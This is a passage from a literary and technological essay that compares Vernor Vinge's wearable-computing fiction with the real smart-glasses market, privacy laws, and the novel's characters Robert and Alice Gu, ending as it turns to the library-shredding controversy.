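*The Challenges of Wearable Computing* (Starner, 2001), published in the same year as "Fast Times at Fairmont High", described the goal of wearable computing as an intelligent assistant, always worn, that augments memory, intellect, creativity, communication and physical abilities. Starner complained that the public judged the field by its gadgets when it was really about a style of interface. He traced the idea to 1960, when Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined the word "cyborg" for a human and machine joined so naturally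 that using the machine takes no more thought than riding a bicycle. In the same year, J. C. R. Licklider described intelligence amplification under an older name, hoping that brains and computers, tightly coupled, would think as no human brain ever had.

To get there, Starner argued, the computer has to be with its user all the time and share the user's experiences, because it must learn how that person reasons. It should detect what is happening around the wearer, choose a suitable way to communicate, and interrupt only with good reason. He admitted that this was ambitious, and he thought power was perhaps the most limiting factor, since batteries were improving much more slowly than chips. One of his more fanciful suggestions was a soldier's computer that ran on food, so that the soldier would have to choose between eating a ration and using it to power a call home.

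Mike's wearable falls well short of Starner's ideal. It carries out his commands very quickly, but nothing in the story suggests that it understands him. The cleverness comes mostly from Mike's skill with his fingers and from the people he can contact.

Starner and Vinge also differ over location tracking. Starner preferred beacons that broadcast their own positions. The wearable uses these signals to work out where it is, and shares that only if the wearer wants it to. His examples were the satellites of the Global Positioning System (GPS) and the Locust, a solar-powered infrared beacon for indoor use that sits beside a ceiling light. Vinge's localizers find each other, so the network tracks everybody's location. This keeps players at Pyramid Hill from crashing into each other while they are in separate imaginary worlds, but it gives up the privacy that Starner was trying to protect.

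Goldstein went looking for early versions of everything in the story. Besides Aether Wire's localizers and Microvision's displays, he found these:

- At the University of South Australia, Bruce Thomas, Wayne Piekarski and colleagues had adapted the shooting game Quake to their campus. Players carried backpacks full of equipment and saw monsters among the real buildings. The game worked well at more than 10 meters from a monster, but closer up the errors in GPS let monsters walk through walls.
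- Sundaresan Jayaraman's SmartShirt, which was machine-washable, had sensors and circuits in the fabric and measured vital signs such as heart rate.
- At NASA's Ames Research Center, a team under Chuck Jorgensen put electrodes on the throat to detect words that a person was only reading silently. The system could recognize "stop", "go" and the ten digits, among a few others.
- Starner's group could identify people by how they blinked and give them some basic control over a computer that way.

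These prototypes are impressive, but each did one thing under favorable conditions. Piekarski advised game designers to put the interesting events in the open, away from walls, where GPS worked. In Vinge's canyon and classroom, every component has to work everywhere at once.

Goldstein wrote that his experts squabbled over how the pieces would fit together but agreed that the fiction would become fact. They disagreed most clearly about the display. Lewis was ready to build the contact lens, while Lanier expected engineers to skip it and put a display inside the eye, just outside the retina, because the connection from there to the brain is already good. Wright's main concern about delay was measuring quickly enough which way a player's head is pointing, and Lanier's was the distance between players.

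Hardly anyone in the article asked whether people would want to wear all this, though Goldstein remarked that few would gladly put on Starner's clip-on display. Lanier said that engineers would have to offer "a more spiritual and more beautiful vision for the future" before the public accepted any of it. His comment about adoption has held up better than Lewis's budget, though it sounds vague.

### Smart glasses in 2025 and 2026

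Goldstein dated Mike's world to about 2020, and *Rainbows End* moved it to 2025. By the real 2025, people could buy computers to wear on their faces, but most hadn't, and the devices were glasses instead of contact lenses.

Meta makes its smart glasses with EssilorLuxottica, the company behind Ray-Ban. Kahan (2026), in *אפילו קיילי ג'נר גויסה*, a report for the Israeli news site Ynet, put Meta's 2025 sales at about 7 million pairs, more than 80% of the market. People buy over 100 million smartwatches and more than a billion smartphones a year, so well over 100 phones are sold for each pair of Meta's glasses.

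Meta's $299 line of glasses would disappoint Mike because it has cameras, speakers and a voice assistant but no screen. It can identify a tree for the wearer but can't make the tree look like a tentacle. Models with a display in the lens cost more. The Meta Ray-Ban Display, released in September 2025, comes with a wristband that reads the electrical signals of the wearer's muscles. Goldstein described a very similar method, but in a shirt rather than at the wrist.

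Sales are still rising, but more slowly than investors had hoped. EssilorLuxottica's wearables revenue, which includes glasses with hearing aids, grew 20%, according to EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026). Sales of the Ray-Ban Meta glasses slowed in the third quarter of 2026, according to KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*. Analysts in that article partly attributed a long slump in EssilorLuxottica's share price to privacy concerns. Google was due to launch its own glasses by the end of the year.

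It was Google's second attempt. The company announced Google Glass in 2012, and some bars banned it before it was officially on sale. Novak (2026), in *Did Google Glass Wearers Actually Get Punched in the Face?*, found no case of a wearer being punched in the face, although people remember it happening. He found two incidents in San Francisco in 2014 in which the wearers said somebody pulled the device off their faces. But in a Pew survey that year, 53% of Americans thought it would be a change for the worse if implants or devices like Glass fed people information, and 37% thought it would be a change for the better.

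Glass also strained the eyes and had a very short battery life, so it might have failed anyway. Those problems are less severe in Meta's glasses, but they have met the same hostility. People call them "pervert glasses" because some men use them to film women they approach in public and then post the videos. One of the confrontations Novak describes took place in Pacific Beach, in San Diego.

Among the places where the debate is easy to follow, Britain has gone furthest toward restrictions. Parallel Parliament's *Digital Exploitation of Women and Girls Debate* (2026) records a January 2026 debate in which a Liberal Democrat member described footage of women outside nightclubs, at gyms and on beaches. Filming someone with intent to cause harassment became an offense on April 1, as the minister Jess Phillips announced in Westminster Brief's *Non-consensual Filming* (2026). The law covers any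 camera but requires proof of intent.

On November 4 the safeguarding minister, Satvir Kaur, told the House of Commons that the government was looking into restricting the use of smart glasses in certain settings and their sale to certain users. Black quotes the Guardian's account at length in *Mixed messages on smart glasses* (2026). Kaur also called the glasses a "gamechanger" for people with impaired vision. The government gave no timetable, according to EconoTimes' *UK Weighs Smart-Glasses Restrictions After MPs Raise Privacy Concerns* (2026).

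The Liberal Democrats proposed on November 30 that shops should sell camera glasses only to blind and partially sighted people, and that the glasses should have recording lights that wearers can't switch off (Faisal, 2026, *UK Urged to Limit Camera Smart Glasses to Blind Buyers Only*). Courts in England and Wales confiscate smart glasses at the door and return them on the way out, according to Bolt Burdon Kemp's *Court ban on Meta smart glasses shines spotlight on covert recording risks*. Australia has banned smart glasses in places such as pools, gyms and government buildings, according to TechRadar's *Putting the 'ban' in Meta Ray-Ban*.

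The UK Parliament has banned smart glasses from its premises starting December 7. According to The News International's *Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses face ban across UK Parliament estate* (2026), the ban includes pin badges with cameras and some headphones, but exempts phones and current smartwatches. Phones can also record conversations, but they are presumably exempt because people usually notice when somebody points one at them.

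It is hard to tell how widely the public shares this hostility. A petition on the UK Parliament website to ban recording glasses in public closed with 765 signatures, short of the 10,000 that would have required a government reply.

People were using wearable computers secretly before any of these products existed. Starner suggests that the first electronic wearable may have been a machine that the mathematicians Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon had built by 1961 to beat casinos at roulette. One man timed the ball with switches in his shoes, and another heard the prediction through an earpiece whose wires matched his skin and hair. Ensemble coding is also meant to go unnoticed. Vinge treats it as a handy social skill, like whispering, and gives little thought to the person facing the wearer.

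Vinge's characters take constant observation for granted. During Chumlig's class, Mike switches between the viewpoints of other students and random cameras around the room, and nobody objects. The Friends of Privacy protect people from exposure by hiding the truth among false data. Vinge didn't foresee objections to wearable cameras, such as a legislature asking visitors to take off their smart glasses.

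### The functions came first

Vinge predicted what people would do with wearables much more accurately than how many people would wear them. In 2009, more than a decade before the story is set, Lamantia cited a phone application called Wikitude that laid information from Wikipedia and maps over the live picture from the phone's camera. Wikitude served the same function as Mike's wearable, but on a small handheld screen.

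In 2001, Starner imagined a box the size of a deck of cards, with wireless earphones, cameras and other accessories around it. The box would have a light but no screen. Most people now carry a similar box, often with wireless earphones and sometimes with a watch. But theirs has a good screen, which may have given them less reason to wear another on their face.

The shared overlay also depends on equipment that others must provide. In the story, the county covers even a dry canyon with localizers, and small drones drop new ones at twilight to fill gaps. No public authority runs anything like this today. Mike's castle needs the county's nodes and friends with compatible lenses, and few people would buy the lenses before the rest was in place.

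This could still turn out to be a mistake about timing. Seven million pairs is a lot for a product that so many people dislike, and the glasses have an obvious use for blind and partially sighted people. WorldbyStorm (2026) mentions in *‘Smart’ glasses, old problems* that Meta has donated thousands of pairs to the charity Vision Ireland. But in *Rainbows End*, nearly everyone uses wearable computers by 2025, and those who can't are close to unemployable. Blount says he refused to learn because he thought it demeaning, like an executive doing his own typing, and that he suffered badly for it.

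The missing contact lenses matter less for intelligence amplification than one might expect. In *A singularity sensation*, a 2012 interview with Costello, Vinge said that the world already had a glut of data. People really wanted the ability to work with it and reach conclusions, and he thought this was slipping beyond unaided humans. He put his hopes in automatic processing and in very large numbers of intelligent people coordinating over networks. He said that people who took part badly in this would be at a substantial disadvantage, and he didn't exclude himself.

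Chumlig teaches much the same thing, telling her students, "In the end, you've got to know something about something." They can ask questions on "answer boards", where strangers work on problems together without pay, but someone who knows no genetics gets nothing out of a genetics board, however good the interface is.

Her point applies to the best example of amplification in the story, which happens across a table. Xu once designed one of the chips in the museum section of the parts catalog, but she can no longer understand a current technical paper. She has no wearable, so Mike connects her laptop to his view of the catalog. Even on that poor display, she notices that the little wings look unstable. She works out a power system for them with virtually no help from the network, while he handles the stability in under an hour, using standard simulation packages that would have taken her days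 to set up. The first batch all crash, but three generations later they all fly.

Neither Mike nor Xu could have done this alone that afternoon, and the wearable supplied only part of what they lacked. Mike barely understands the mathematics in his tools, so he needs someone who can see what is wrong with a wing. Xu needs the tools and can afford the best beginner's wearable on the market, but Vinge ends the story before she has to learn to use it.

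## Robert Gu, an old man who learns to wear

"Synthetic Serendipity" ends before Xu learns to wear. *Rainbows End* follows an old man, Robert Gu, through the whole process, and he is a much less willing student than Xu. Gu is a seventy-five-year-old poet who used to take pride in ignoring computers. Colin Harvey, reviewing the novel for Strange Horizons, calls him a misanthropic bully. When the novel introduces him, he is just emerging from years of Alzheimer's disease.

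Vinge tells this part from Robert's point of view, in the novel's second chapter. At first Robert notices only blurs and mumbling, and wants to go home to Bishop, California, where he grew up. He thinks the large man who claims to be his son is a thug. Then the blurs sharpen. His granddaughter, Miri, walks beside his wheelchair on a tour of the neighborhood, and he mistakes her for his little sister Cara, though she seems suspiciously well behaved. That night he stays awake and thinks, very slowly, until he remembers that Cara died in 2006, when she was fifty-one, and that they hadn't spoken for years.

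John W. Campbell had told Vinge that nobody could write the story of the first amplified human. Here Vinge does write from inside a mind that is rapidly becoming more capable, but it starts far below normal and is heading toward a state readers know from experience.

Robert had wasted away to eighty pounds before a new treatment worked where years of conventional medicine had failed. His son Bob has mixed feelings about the recovery, and thinks that if this were a Western, its title would be "The Return of the SOB". Bob fondly remembers family evenings of reading poetry aloud. But his mother, Lena, left Robert after years of his subtle abuse, and Bob later learned from Cara that Robert had treated other people much worse than he ever treated his son.

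Bob is right to worry. The treatments leave Robert looking about eighteen, according to a 2007 review by Russ Allbery, and his old temper comes back along with his health, but his poetry does not. In Shmoop's *Rainbows End Chapter 7 Summary*, part of an online study guide, Robert wakes up one day realizing that he can no longer write great poems. He hunts through the house for paper and printed books and finds his Ezra Pound in the basement. When it doesn't help, he turns on Miri and calls her a simpleton. Bob threatens to put him in a retirement home. Harvey dates the change in Robert's behavior from this threat, because Robert stands to lose the only family he has left.

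### From a folding screen to wearing

Robert's first computer after his recovery is a screen he can fold up like a sheet of paper. According to TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling, such screens are already obsolete in the novel's world. He can look things up on it, but the people around him are surrounded by images he can't see.

Motai (2011), in *The impact of emergent technologies on interpersonal and community interaction*, describes Robert's school as a vocational high school for less gifted teenagers and for adults who can't keep up with the technology. He can't rely on what he used to know about machines either. Engineers in 2025 build things out of sealed modules, and only the manufacturers know what is inside. Sellar (2008), in *Rainbows End, by Vernor Vinge*, observes that you can't fix a car when everything under the hood is a black box. Robert loses patience and cuts a module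 open, and it explodes.

Juan Orozco, a classmate, teaches Robert to wear. Early on, when a graduate student named Zulfikar Sharif calls to ask for an interview about the poems, Robert sees bright lights and thinks he is having a stroke (Shmoop, *Rainbows End Chapter 11 Summary*). He doesn't become an enthusiast. In a passage that James Pulizzi quotes in the Los Angeles Review of Books, Robert rides into the desert as far as the car will go, then enjoys walking on into the dark, where only emergency wireless reaches him.

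The main subject at school is search and analysis, taught by Louise Chumlig. In *Vinge's Singular Vision*, a 2006 review of the novel in MIT Technology Review, *Whole Earth Catalog* founder Stewart Brand described this as the core skill for both the young and the rejuvenated old, "the heart of the economy". It requires more than skill with a search engine, which gives nobody an advantage when everyone can look up a fact instantly. Students have to find out who knows what, how they know it, and whether they are showing or hiding it, and then get those people to work with them. Pulizzi thinks the ability to form alliances with experts in other fields has become the most important skill.

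Robert, a former Stanford professor, presumably knows how to do research. He finds it harder to form alliances because he thinks nearly everyone he meets is subliterate. He also thinks Chumlig is a cretin. His classmates don't think much better of her, as they believe she couldn't keep up with the clever students at her last school. By the end he admires how she pushes each student to the limit. In a line quoted in Shmoop's *Louise Chumlig*, she claims only to have shown them "how to use what they have and what the world has".

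### Two orchestras and a delay

Robert and Juan become partners for Chumlig's composition class. Juan isn't acting purely out of kindness, since somebody has recruited him to befriend old people, but he soon gets something he wants from the arrangement. Harvey explains that anyone in this world can make a film, but hardly anyone has put in the years of study that good writing takes. Juan realizes that Robert can do something with words that almost nobody else can, though Robert knows the piece Juan admires is only a shadow of his best work. In return, Juan gives Robert lessons in wearing.

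For their final project, they have an orchestra and chorus in Boston perform with an orchestra and chorus in Punta Arenas, at the southern tip of Chile. The two cities are more than 10,000 kilometers apart, so even over optical fiber each group hears the other at least 50 milliseconds late, and a real network adds delays that vary from moment to moment. If both groups follow what they hear, each waits for the other and the music slows down.

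Robert's answer is a synchronization algorithm. No algorithm can make the signals travel faster, so a program like this has to hide the delay. This is fairly easy to do for an audience, because the program can hold back the nearer sound until the farther one arrives. It is harder for the performers, who have to respond to each other. If one group leads and the other follows, listeners in the followers' city hear both groups in time, but the leaders hear their partners late. The program could also predict what the distant players are about to do, as Jaron Lanier wanted to do for people sharing a virtual room. Prediction should work better for music than for conversation, since the score already fixes most of what comes next.

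The performance goes well enough that Winston Blount, Robert's old enemy from his university days, comes over to congratulate him. Robert has to admit that Juan wrote the words. In a line quoted in Shmoop's *Juan and Robert's Final Project*, he says that he had worked with Juan all semester but on this piece "just critiqued the final effort". Tommie Parker, an elderly hacker, says that in the old days Robert could have patented the algorithm.

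Robert, the poet, has written the software, while Juan, who knew about computers, has written the lyrics. Juan is arguably the clearest case of amplification in this part of the novel. He starts out believing that he can't write and ends up writing for two choruses, with help from a demanding critic and without taking a drug or losing a talent.

### Amplified or replaced

Robert loses much more. John Walker's site Fourmilab (2012) describes Robert's recovery from dementia as complete, except that he can no longer look at the world from the oblique angle that made his poetry compelling. Instead, he has a gift for mathematics and engineering, which Allbery calls unwanted. In one scene Xiu Xiang, the novel's counterpart to Xu, walks beside him, trying to see a wrecked transport tray. She protests that nobody could get that result from the batteries it is rated for. The rest of what she says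 is too mathematical for Juan, who just saves a recording.

Robert has gained almost everything compared with the dying man he was in the dark room, but he has lost the ability he valued most as a poet in his prime and received one he never asked for. He was in no condition to agree to the exchange. Sellar and Brand both stress that results vary in the novel. Sellar points out that the treatments work only on some conditions in some people, and Brand that some patients recover much more fully than others.

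Wearing can't have caused Robert to lose his gift for poetry, because he discovers the loss in chapter 7 and has only just started wearing in chapter 11. The disease or its cure is the likelier cause, which makes him more a warning about Vinge's Biomedical route than about intelligence amplification. The wearable mainly gives him a way to use the talent he woke up with.

There is a good case that the cure has made Robert a different person. When the course ends, Chumlig tells him that he was almost the reverse of her other students. They had to reach out to learn what they were, but he first had to give up what he had been. "Be sorry for what you lost, Robert, but be happy with what you are," she says. According to Shmoop's *Rainbows End Chapter 35 Summary*, he later tells Sharif that he has lost both his poetic gift and his ability to be horrible to people. If the same damage removed both,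 the nicer man who now has Robert's memories may not be the person who wrote the poems.

That would also answer Allbery's main complaint about the novel. He thought Robert "simply gets better" with very little in the story to explain why, as if the pleasant Robert were the real one and the earlier Robert had been having a bad day. A physical change in the brain wouldn't need much explanation from the plot.

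The order of events counts against this. Pulizzi points out that the cruelty comes back when the poetry does not, so the cure can't have removed both at once. The cruelty fades later, after Bob's threat and months of depending on a teenager. Robert also keeps some feeling for language, since he can still write well enough to impress Juan and judge what Juan writes. And the people he hurt don't treat him as a new person. Sellar says that he has to atone for what he has done, which would make little sense if somebody else had done it. In Shmoop's *epilogue summary*, Robert is still leaving messages for Lena, who hasn't contacted him.

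Robert seems to be the same man with a different talent. Chumlig's remark fits this reading too, if the thing Robert had to give up was his idea of himself as a great poet. But he hardly seems amplified in Vinge's stronger sense. After a semester of hard work, he is a promising engineer who can operate the same equipment as everyone else, and he takes a job at Comms-R-Us working on transmitting the sense of touch.

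### The Stranger's offer

Robert might have accepted his loss sooner if nobody had offered to reverse it. Rabbit, as the Mysterious Stranger, promises to give him back his poetry. In return, according to Pulizzi, Robert must betray his daughter-in-law, Alice. Motai notes that he agrees without knowing what the plan is for. Harvey calls the bargain a Faustian pact and the Stranger Robert's Mephistopheles, which seems about right, except that Robert, unlike Faust, doesn't get what he was promised.

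According to Shmoop's *The Mysterious Stranger*, Robert is already more interested in the synchronization problem than in talking to Sharif about his poems when the Stranger first approaches him. Oddly, he betrays his family to recover his old mind just as he is starting to enjoy his new one.

Vinge doesn't mention this danger in his arguments for keeping humans inside the process. A person who loses something to an enhancement will badly want it back, and anyone who can plausibly promise to restore it has power over them. The Stranger can recruit Robert without irresistible persuasion. He only needs to know what Robert has lost, which isn't hard to find out in a world with so little privacy.

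Robert eventually puts his family first. During the break-in at the laboratory, he shields Miri, the girl he had called a simpleton, and loses his left arm, according to Shmoop's *Rainbows End Chapter 33 Summary*. Allbery says Robert has some strong emotional moments late in the book, but finds them clichéd. He thinks Vinge included all the experiences needed to change Robert but never showed enough of what was going on inside Robert's head. Harvey disagrees and considers Robert to be Vinge's finest creation to date.

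### The returning sleeper

Writers have often used a sleeper who wakes in the future to explain that future to readers. Orzel (2006), in *Vernor Vinge, Rainbows End [Library of Babel]* found Robert's illness almost as transparent a device as freezing a character and thawing him out later, but thought it worked because Robert's ignorance gives the other characters a reason to explain things, and his fear and reluctance are believable. Orzel had expected to dislike the book but decided it might be the best Singularity novel he had read, because Vinge approaches the subject "edge-on", through people at the margins struggling to understand what is happening.

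In *Personal computing*, Cory Doctorow (2026), a science fiction writer and a friend of Vinge's, compares Robert to Rip Van Winkle. He argues that Vinge handles the idea much better than almost anyone else who has tried it, including H. G. Wells. One difference he points out is that Robert isn't alone, because the cure wakes a huge cohort of patients, some of whom have been absent for decades. Doctorow also thinks the descriptions of a failing mind are convincing because Vinge had Parkinson's disease, which killed him in 2024. That is possible, but the novel came out eighteen years before he died.

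Doctorow once suggested to Vinge that the Singularity is really about getting old. Someone who is good with technology when young later has no time to keep up, finds new devices baffling, and concludes that they are beyond human understanding. Vinge laughed and said that Doctorow wasn't wrong.

The idea describes Robert very well. Dyer-Bennet likewise reads the book as a near-Singularity that is already beyond many of the adults living through it. But Robert can catch up because other people understand his new world and are willing to teach him. Nobody could teach him after a Singularity as Vinge defined it, because even the thirteen-year-olds wouldn't understand the world. Sellar, a former student of Vinge's at a writing workshop, more carefully describes Robert's experience as a foretaste of the dizziness an ordinary person would feel at the start of a soft takeoff.

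A sleeper is also a strange choice for showing gradual change, because everyone else had years to get used to wearing and Robert encounters it all at once. His confusion shows how much the world has changed, but not what it was like to live through the change.

Blount is better evidence on that point because he was never ill. He lived through every small step, refused to learn and ended up in the same classes as Robert, so a slow transition didn't protect him. Harvey complained that Vinge, like many technophiles, underestimated how strongly most people resist change, and that the book felt set twenty years too early. The slow sales of smart glasses support Harvey's doubts about the date, but Vinge did include some resisters. Parker still carries a laptop instead of wearing a computer, and boasts that he can see the illusions only when he wants to. Xiang, who becomes his girlfriend, thinks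 he is just afraid to try anything new.

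## Alice Gu, the Marines and their analysts

Alice Gu, Robert's daughter-in-law, has let the military put one expert's skill after another into her head, and on some nights she also directs about 1,500 specialists at once. These are the two main ways the novel's governments make their people more capable. Both work, but both cause problems that wearable computers alone do not.

Alice first appears in chapter 2 of the novel, running support for an American delegation in Jakarta and covering for a Secretary Martinez. At the same time, she appears as an image in her California living room, where she and her husband, Bob, discuss what their daughter should call Robert. She breaks off to chat with officials in Bahasa, Mandarin and Goodenuf English. Bob understands only the English. She graduated first in her class at Annapolis, the US naval academy, and would be a general by now if her superiors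 hadn't found "more productive and dangerous work" for her.

### Just-in-time training

The dangerous part is just-in-time training, or JITT, which very quickly gives a person a skill that would normally take years to learn. Pulizzi describes it as downloading knowledge into the brain. Brand's example is a new language. According to TV Tropes, each use seems to add a single skill, and the side effects are so severe that nobody outside the intelligence community is allowed to use it. Vinge is much less specific about how JITT works than about wearable computers.

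Of the routes in Vinge's 1993 paper, wearable computing clearly belongs to the close link between person and computer. JITT fits better under the Biomedical route, because the improvement stays in the brain after the equipment is gone. The fit is imperfect, since computers presumably do the teaching. But the difference would show in Fairmont's naked exam, where Juan Orozco would lose most of his advantages and Alice would keep hers.

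Alice also can't take them off, while Bob can turn down his display. In chapter 20, he does so before going on duty and finds himself at an ordinary desk next to a coffee machine.

Juan plans to learn each new skill in days and then move on to its replacement. JITT would be ideal for the learning, but moving on depends on being able to put the old skill aside.

Even when the training goes well, preparing for one job can apparently make a person less suited to another. Alice is one of a handful of people qualified both to command a military watch and to serve as its top analyst. On the night of the break-in she can only be the analyst, because she is currently trained for an audit of San Diego's biology laboratories.

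### Skills that won't let go

Brand says the training is so immersive that a person may get permanently stuck in it. The librarian Carlos Rivera, one of Robert's fellow conspirators, seems to be a mild case, since he can still hold down a job and help plan a break-in. When the group votes on a date for it in chapter 18, he agrees in Mandarin and then adds "Yes." TV Tropes attributes his lapses to his military training, though this one could be an affectation. If the training is the cause, he still has the skill but has lost some control over when he uses it. Bob knows of more serious cases, the "JITT-heads" in veterans' hospitals, and Alice has trained a dozen times more than the worst of them.

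In chapter 23, Bob begins to fear that Alice is about to join them. He commands the watch over the southwestern United States that night, and she runs its analysts. She has just finished the most extensive training of her life, for the audit, and Bob guesses that nobody in the world knows more about laboratory automation. He suspects that a riot at the university is a diversion from something elsewhere in the region. Whenever he steers the analysts toward a wider view, Alice pulls them back to the laboratories around the campus. She has already diverted the virologists and commandeered the genomics division of the Centers for Disease Control. The laboratories' security looks cleaner the harder she probes it.

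Bob blames the training and thinks about relieving Alice of duty. But that sounds too much like their recent fights at home, so he drops the idea and moves his own people away from San Diego issues.

Alice is right to focus on the laboratories, because the riot is cover for a break-in there and the intruders are already inside. Her training has made her the best available judge of the laboratories, but it has also given Bob, her commander, a reason to ignore her. He has no good way to tell whether her focus comes from expert judgment or from a symptom she can't control, and she may not be able to tell either.

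Alfred Vaz, the Indian spymaster secretly protecting his own project in the laboratories, has made Alice's position worse by planting a file containing a visual pattern that harms only her. He knows that her duties will lead her to it. He spends the next few chapters wondering whether she is still functioning.

Alice later returns to the program, and her marriage suffers for it, according to a 2013 review on Kara.Reviews. TV Tropes links her return to the great powers' alarm at discovering that somebody has subverted the security logic built into everyone's computers. Allbery complained that her subplot "goes mysteriously nowhere". That is fair if one expects it to resolve, but her return is believable because her employer will always have another emergency.

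### Forty-eight Marines

Bob's watch lasts four hours, about as long as his Marines can stay fully alert without drugs. He has four squads of twelve Marines to protect around 100 million people from mass destruction, or roughly one Marine for every two million people. A twentieth-century second lieutenant could have commanded a unit that size (chapter 20), but Bob is a lieutenant colonel. His Marines control thousands of vehicles, most of them no bigger than model airplanes, and enough firepower to finish almost any war in history.

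About 1,500 dedicated analysts also support the watch, some 31 for each Marine, and they draw on hundreds of thousands of services and millions of embedded processors. By chapter 23, Alice has doubled the number of analysts.

Vinge gave slightly different figures in *Shaun Farrell interviews Vernor Vinge* (Farrell, 2006), where he said that only about 25 Marines take part in the operation at the climax, with thousands of analysts behind them. He was illustrating that the normal people in the novel are "already strange by our standards". His other example was Vaz, who seems implausibly good at everything, as villains in melodrama often do, unless the reader remembers his staff. Vaz runs secret biological research, but Vinge thought he probably had no background in biology. Vinge described Rabbit, the fixer Vaz hires, as a more extreme case of the same thing.

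Vinge's officials work with their staffs more quickly and closely than presidents and generals have. That is one answer to the objection that important people have long had large staffs and nobody considers them superhuman. When Vaz and two colleagues meet Rabbit at a café in chapter 1, an estimate hangs in the air above Rabbit's head, giving a 75% probability that whoever is behind the image is in North America. Vaz can use the estimate while he is still speaking, instead of waiting until the next meeting as he might with an ordinary staff.

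His analysts have a decent claim to be part of his thinking by Clark and Chalmers' standards, because he relies on them constantly, can usually reach them at once and trusts most of what they tell him. They resemble Otto's notebook much more than Bertie Todd's unwitting helpers do.

On the night of the break-in, Vaz loses his military link for a few minutes and is also in the position of Otto without his notebook. He notices two children on bicycles who don't seem to belong to the riot and wants to ask his analysts about them, but can't. After the link comes back, an analyst reviewing old video flags the same children, who are Juan and Alice's daughter, Miri. They soon reach his door, and he steps out to deal with them. His link is still working, and his analysts in Mumbai are estimating how long he has before the campus police take an interest. Then Juan launches a powered folding bicycle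 at him, and Miri escapes into the tunnels.

### A thousand conjectures at once

The novel's prologue best demonstrates how an analyst team works. Günberk Braun, the European officer who later brings Vaz into the case, is reorganizing a disease-control center. The center failed to notice an epidemic that schoolchildren in Algiers detected using antibody data from public transport. Braun tests the staff with surprise drills and, on a whim, has them investigate a jump in sales of honeyed nougat that began three minutes after an advertisement at a soccer match.

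Millions of hobbyists had already spent an afternoon on this and concluded that it was a coincidence. People who watch trillions of things will see plenty of one-in-a-million events. The center's specialists went further:

1. They quickly came up with a thousand conjectures and half a million possible tests.
2. They arranged these as search trees, extending the promising branches and cutting the others as results came in.
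3. They showed the match's advertisements to small groups. The nougat advertisement did nothing, but one for a dating service occasionally made people want nougat.
4. They tried the dating advertisement on more specialized groups. It worked on people who had caught a particular virus that July, and had no special effect on people who had caught a close relative of it.

This took two days. Braun's own analysts, who were more numerous and had better resources, needed three more days to get a good idea of who was responsible.

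Discarding lines of inquiry is as important here as opening them. If chance alone produced a convincing result in one test out of ten thousand, half a million tests would produce about fifty false leads. Vinge has his specialists exercise "statistical restraint" throughout, which is unusual in a thriller. He also shows that the system needed luck to find the right question. Braun happened to order the drill, and the prologue is titled "Dumb Luck and Smart Thinking".

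Brand describes the analysts as free-floating swarms that can raise and sift a thousand conjectures at once, but can also collapse into disputes about procedure. People who produce ideas this quickly can produce objections just as quickly. During Bob's watch, the analysts drift between topics as their interests change, and their assessments shift from second to second. He thinks they are as good at demolishing wild theories as at inventing them. They need someone to keep them focused on the problem, which Alice normally does superbly. She can bring even academic civilians into line.

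William H. Stoddard, reviewing the novel in the newsletter *Prometheus* (2006), observed that managing such networks strains even highly skilled people. The library riot supports his point, because nobody else on the watch seems able to do Alice's job when she becomes part of the problem. A fixation now affects the work of some 3,000 people instead of one.

The team can also have the right information and misjudge its importance. At the start of the watch, the analysts give Bob an agreed list of possible threats, including a near-certain riot at the university, possible Indo-European involvement, important laboratories nearby and a rise in illegal computer imports. They even consider whether items on the list are linked, but put the probability below the bottom of their scale. Elsewhere they note an increase in short-term visitors from South Asia, and Vaz is on campus that evening, posing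 as a Bollywood executive. The low estimate was reasonable, since it would have been correct on almost any other night.

### Who decided?

Bob gets closer to the truth by accident. While checking his people for possible conflicts of interest, he finds Xiu Xiang, one of about 300,000 people in the region whom the analysts are tracking because they tinker with hardware. He learns that she is his mother's roommate and that the two women and Miri have spent weeks spying on Robert. The analysts have marked Xiang's connection with Robert as "tenuous".

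It is an excellent lead, since Robert is about to enter the tunnels. Bob puts it aside because it looks like a family matter and he is on duty. A conscientious officer probably should do that, but as a result the best information available to him goes no further.

If the watch fails, an inquiry will have trouble assigning blame. The analysts set the probabilities, Alice directed the analysts, and her training may have been directing her. Bob saw this and hesitated, partly because they are married. The Marines are also outside their usual chain of command, because they belong to the Department of Homeland Security for the night under an arrangement called virtual bureaucracy. Stoddard noted, with some approval, that Vinge's governments use decentralized networks as tools instead of trying to replace them. But the weapons here are not decentralized. Bob's 48 Marines carry what he calls a full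 strategic load, and they depend on conclusions that no single person has reached.

The spymasters have a similar arrangement. Keiko Mitsuri's people in Japan have prepared a "contingency tree", a branching plan showing what the team can still achieve, and still deny, after each kind of mishap. Vaz would have laughed at such automated planning twenty years earlier. When Miri escapes, Vaz, the only one of the three on the scene, is tempted to go after her himself. Braun objects from the other side of the world that this would take him well outside the plan, so Vaz stays where he is and sends a small robot.

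He has found a use for the confusion, though. A second group of analysts, unknown to his partners, has extended the tree to cover the partners finding out what he is doing.

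## The fight over the university library

In the novel, the riot that Bob Gu's analysts expect begins as a protest by a group of retired professors. They want to stop Max Huertas's Librareome Project, which is digitizing the collection of Geisel Library, at the University of California, San Diego, by shredding the books. By the night of the break-in, the protest has attracted millions of strangers who have come to fight over which fantasy world the library should look like.

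### Reading a library by shredding it

Campus Technology's *We Had to Destroy the Library in Order To Save It* (2007) quotes the scene in which Robert Gu watches the shredding. Two handlers pull books off the racks and toss them into a "NaviCloud custom debinder", which tears them up. The scraps fly down a fabric tunnel, where thousands of tiny cameras photograph them repeatedly from every angle before they drop into a bin. The machine then moves forward a foot, leaving another foot of empty shelves behind it.

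A computer then has to put the pages back together. According to *Vernor Vinge's Rainbows End Predicts Shotgun Meme Sequencing* (2006), it matches the unique rip marks at the edges, using software borrowed from genetics. In shotgun sequencing, biologists break many copies of the same DNA at random, read the fragments and join those that overlap, which they do because each copy breaks in different places. A library often has only one copy of a book, and two scraps of a page have no text in common, so the program has to fit the torn edges together.

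Reassembling the shredded books is like solving a very large jigsaw puzzle. If a book tears into 3,000 scraps, about 4.5 million pairs might fit together. Shredding ten such books at once gives 30,000 scraps and about 450 million pairs, so ten times as much paper requires a hundred times as many comparisons. Software can presumably rule out most pairs by comparing paper and type, but it still makes mistakes, and some pages go missing.

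An ordinary scanner needs somebody or something to turn the pages in order without damaging them. Huertas's machine is faster because it doesn't need order or care, and it can get through the whole collection within days. Vinge told Farrell that the digitization was "so fast it took no prisoners". Leichter (2026) wrote in *Magnetic media destruction question*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, that people could apparently now more or less build such a machine.

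### The case against the shredder

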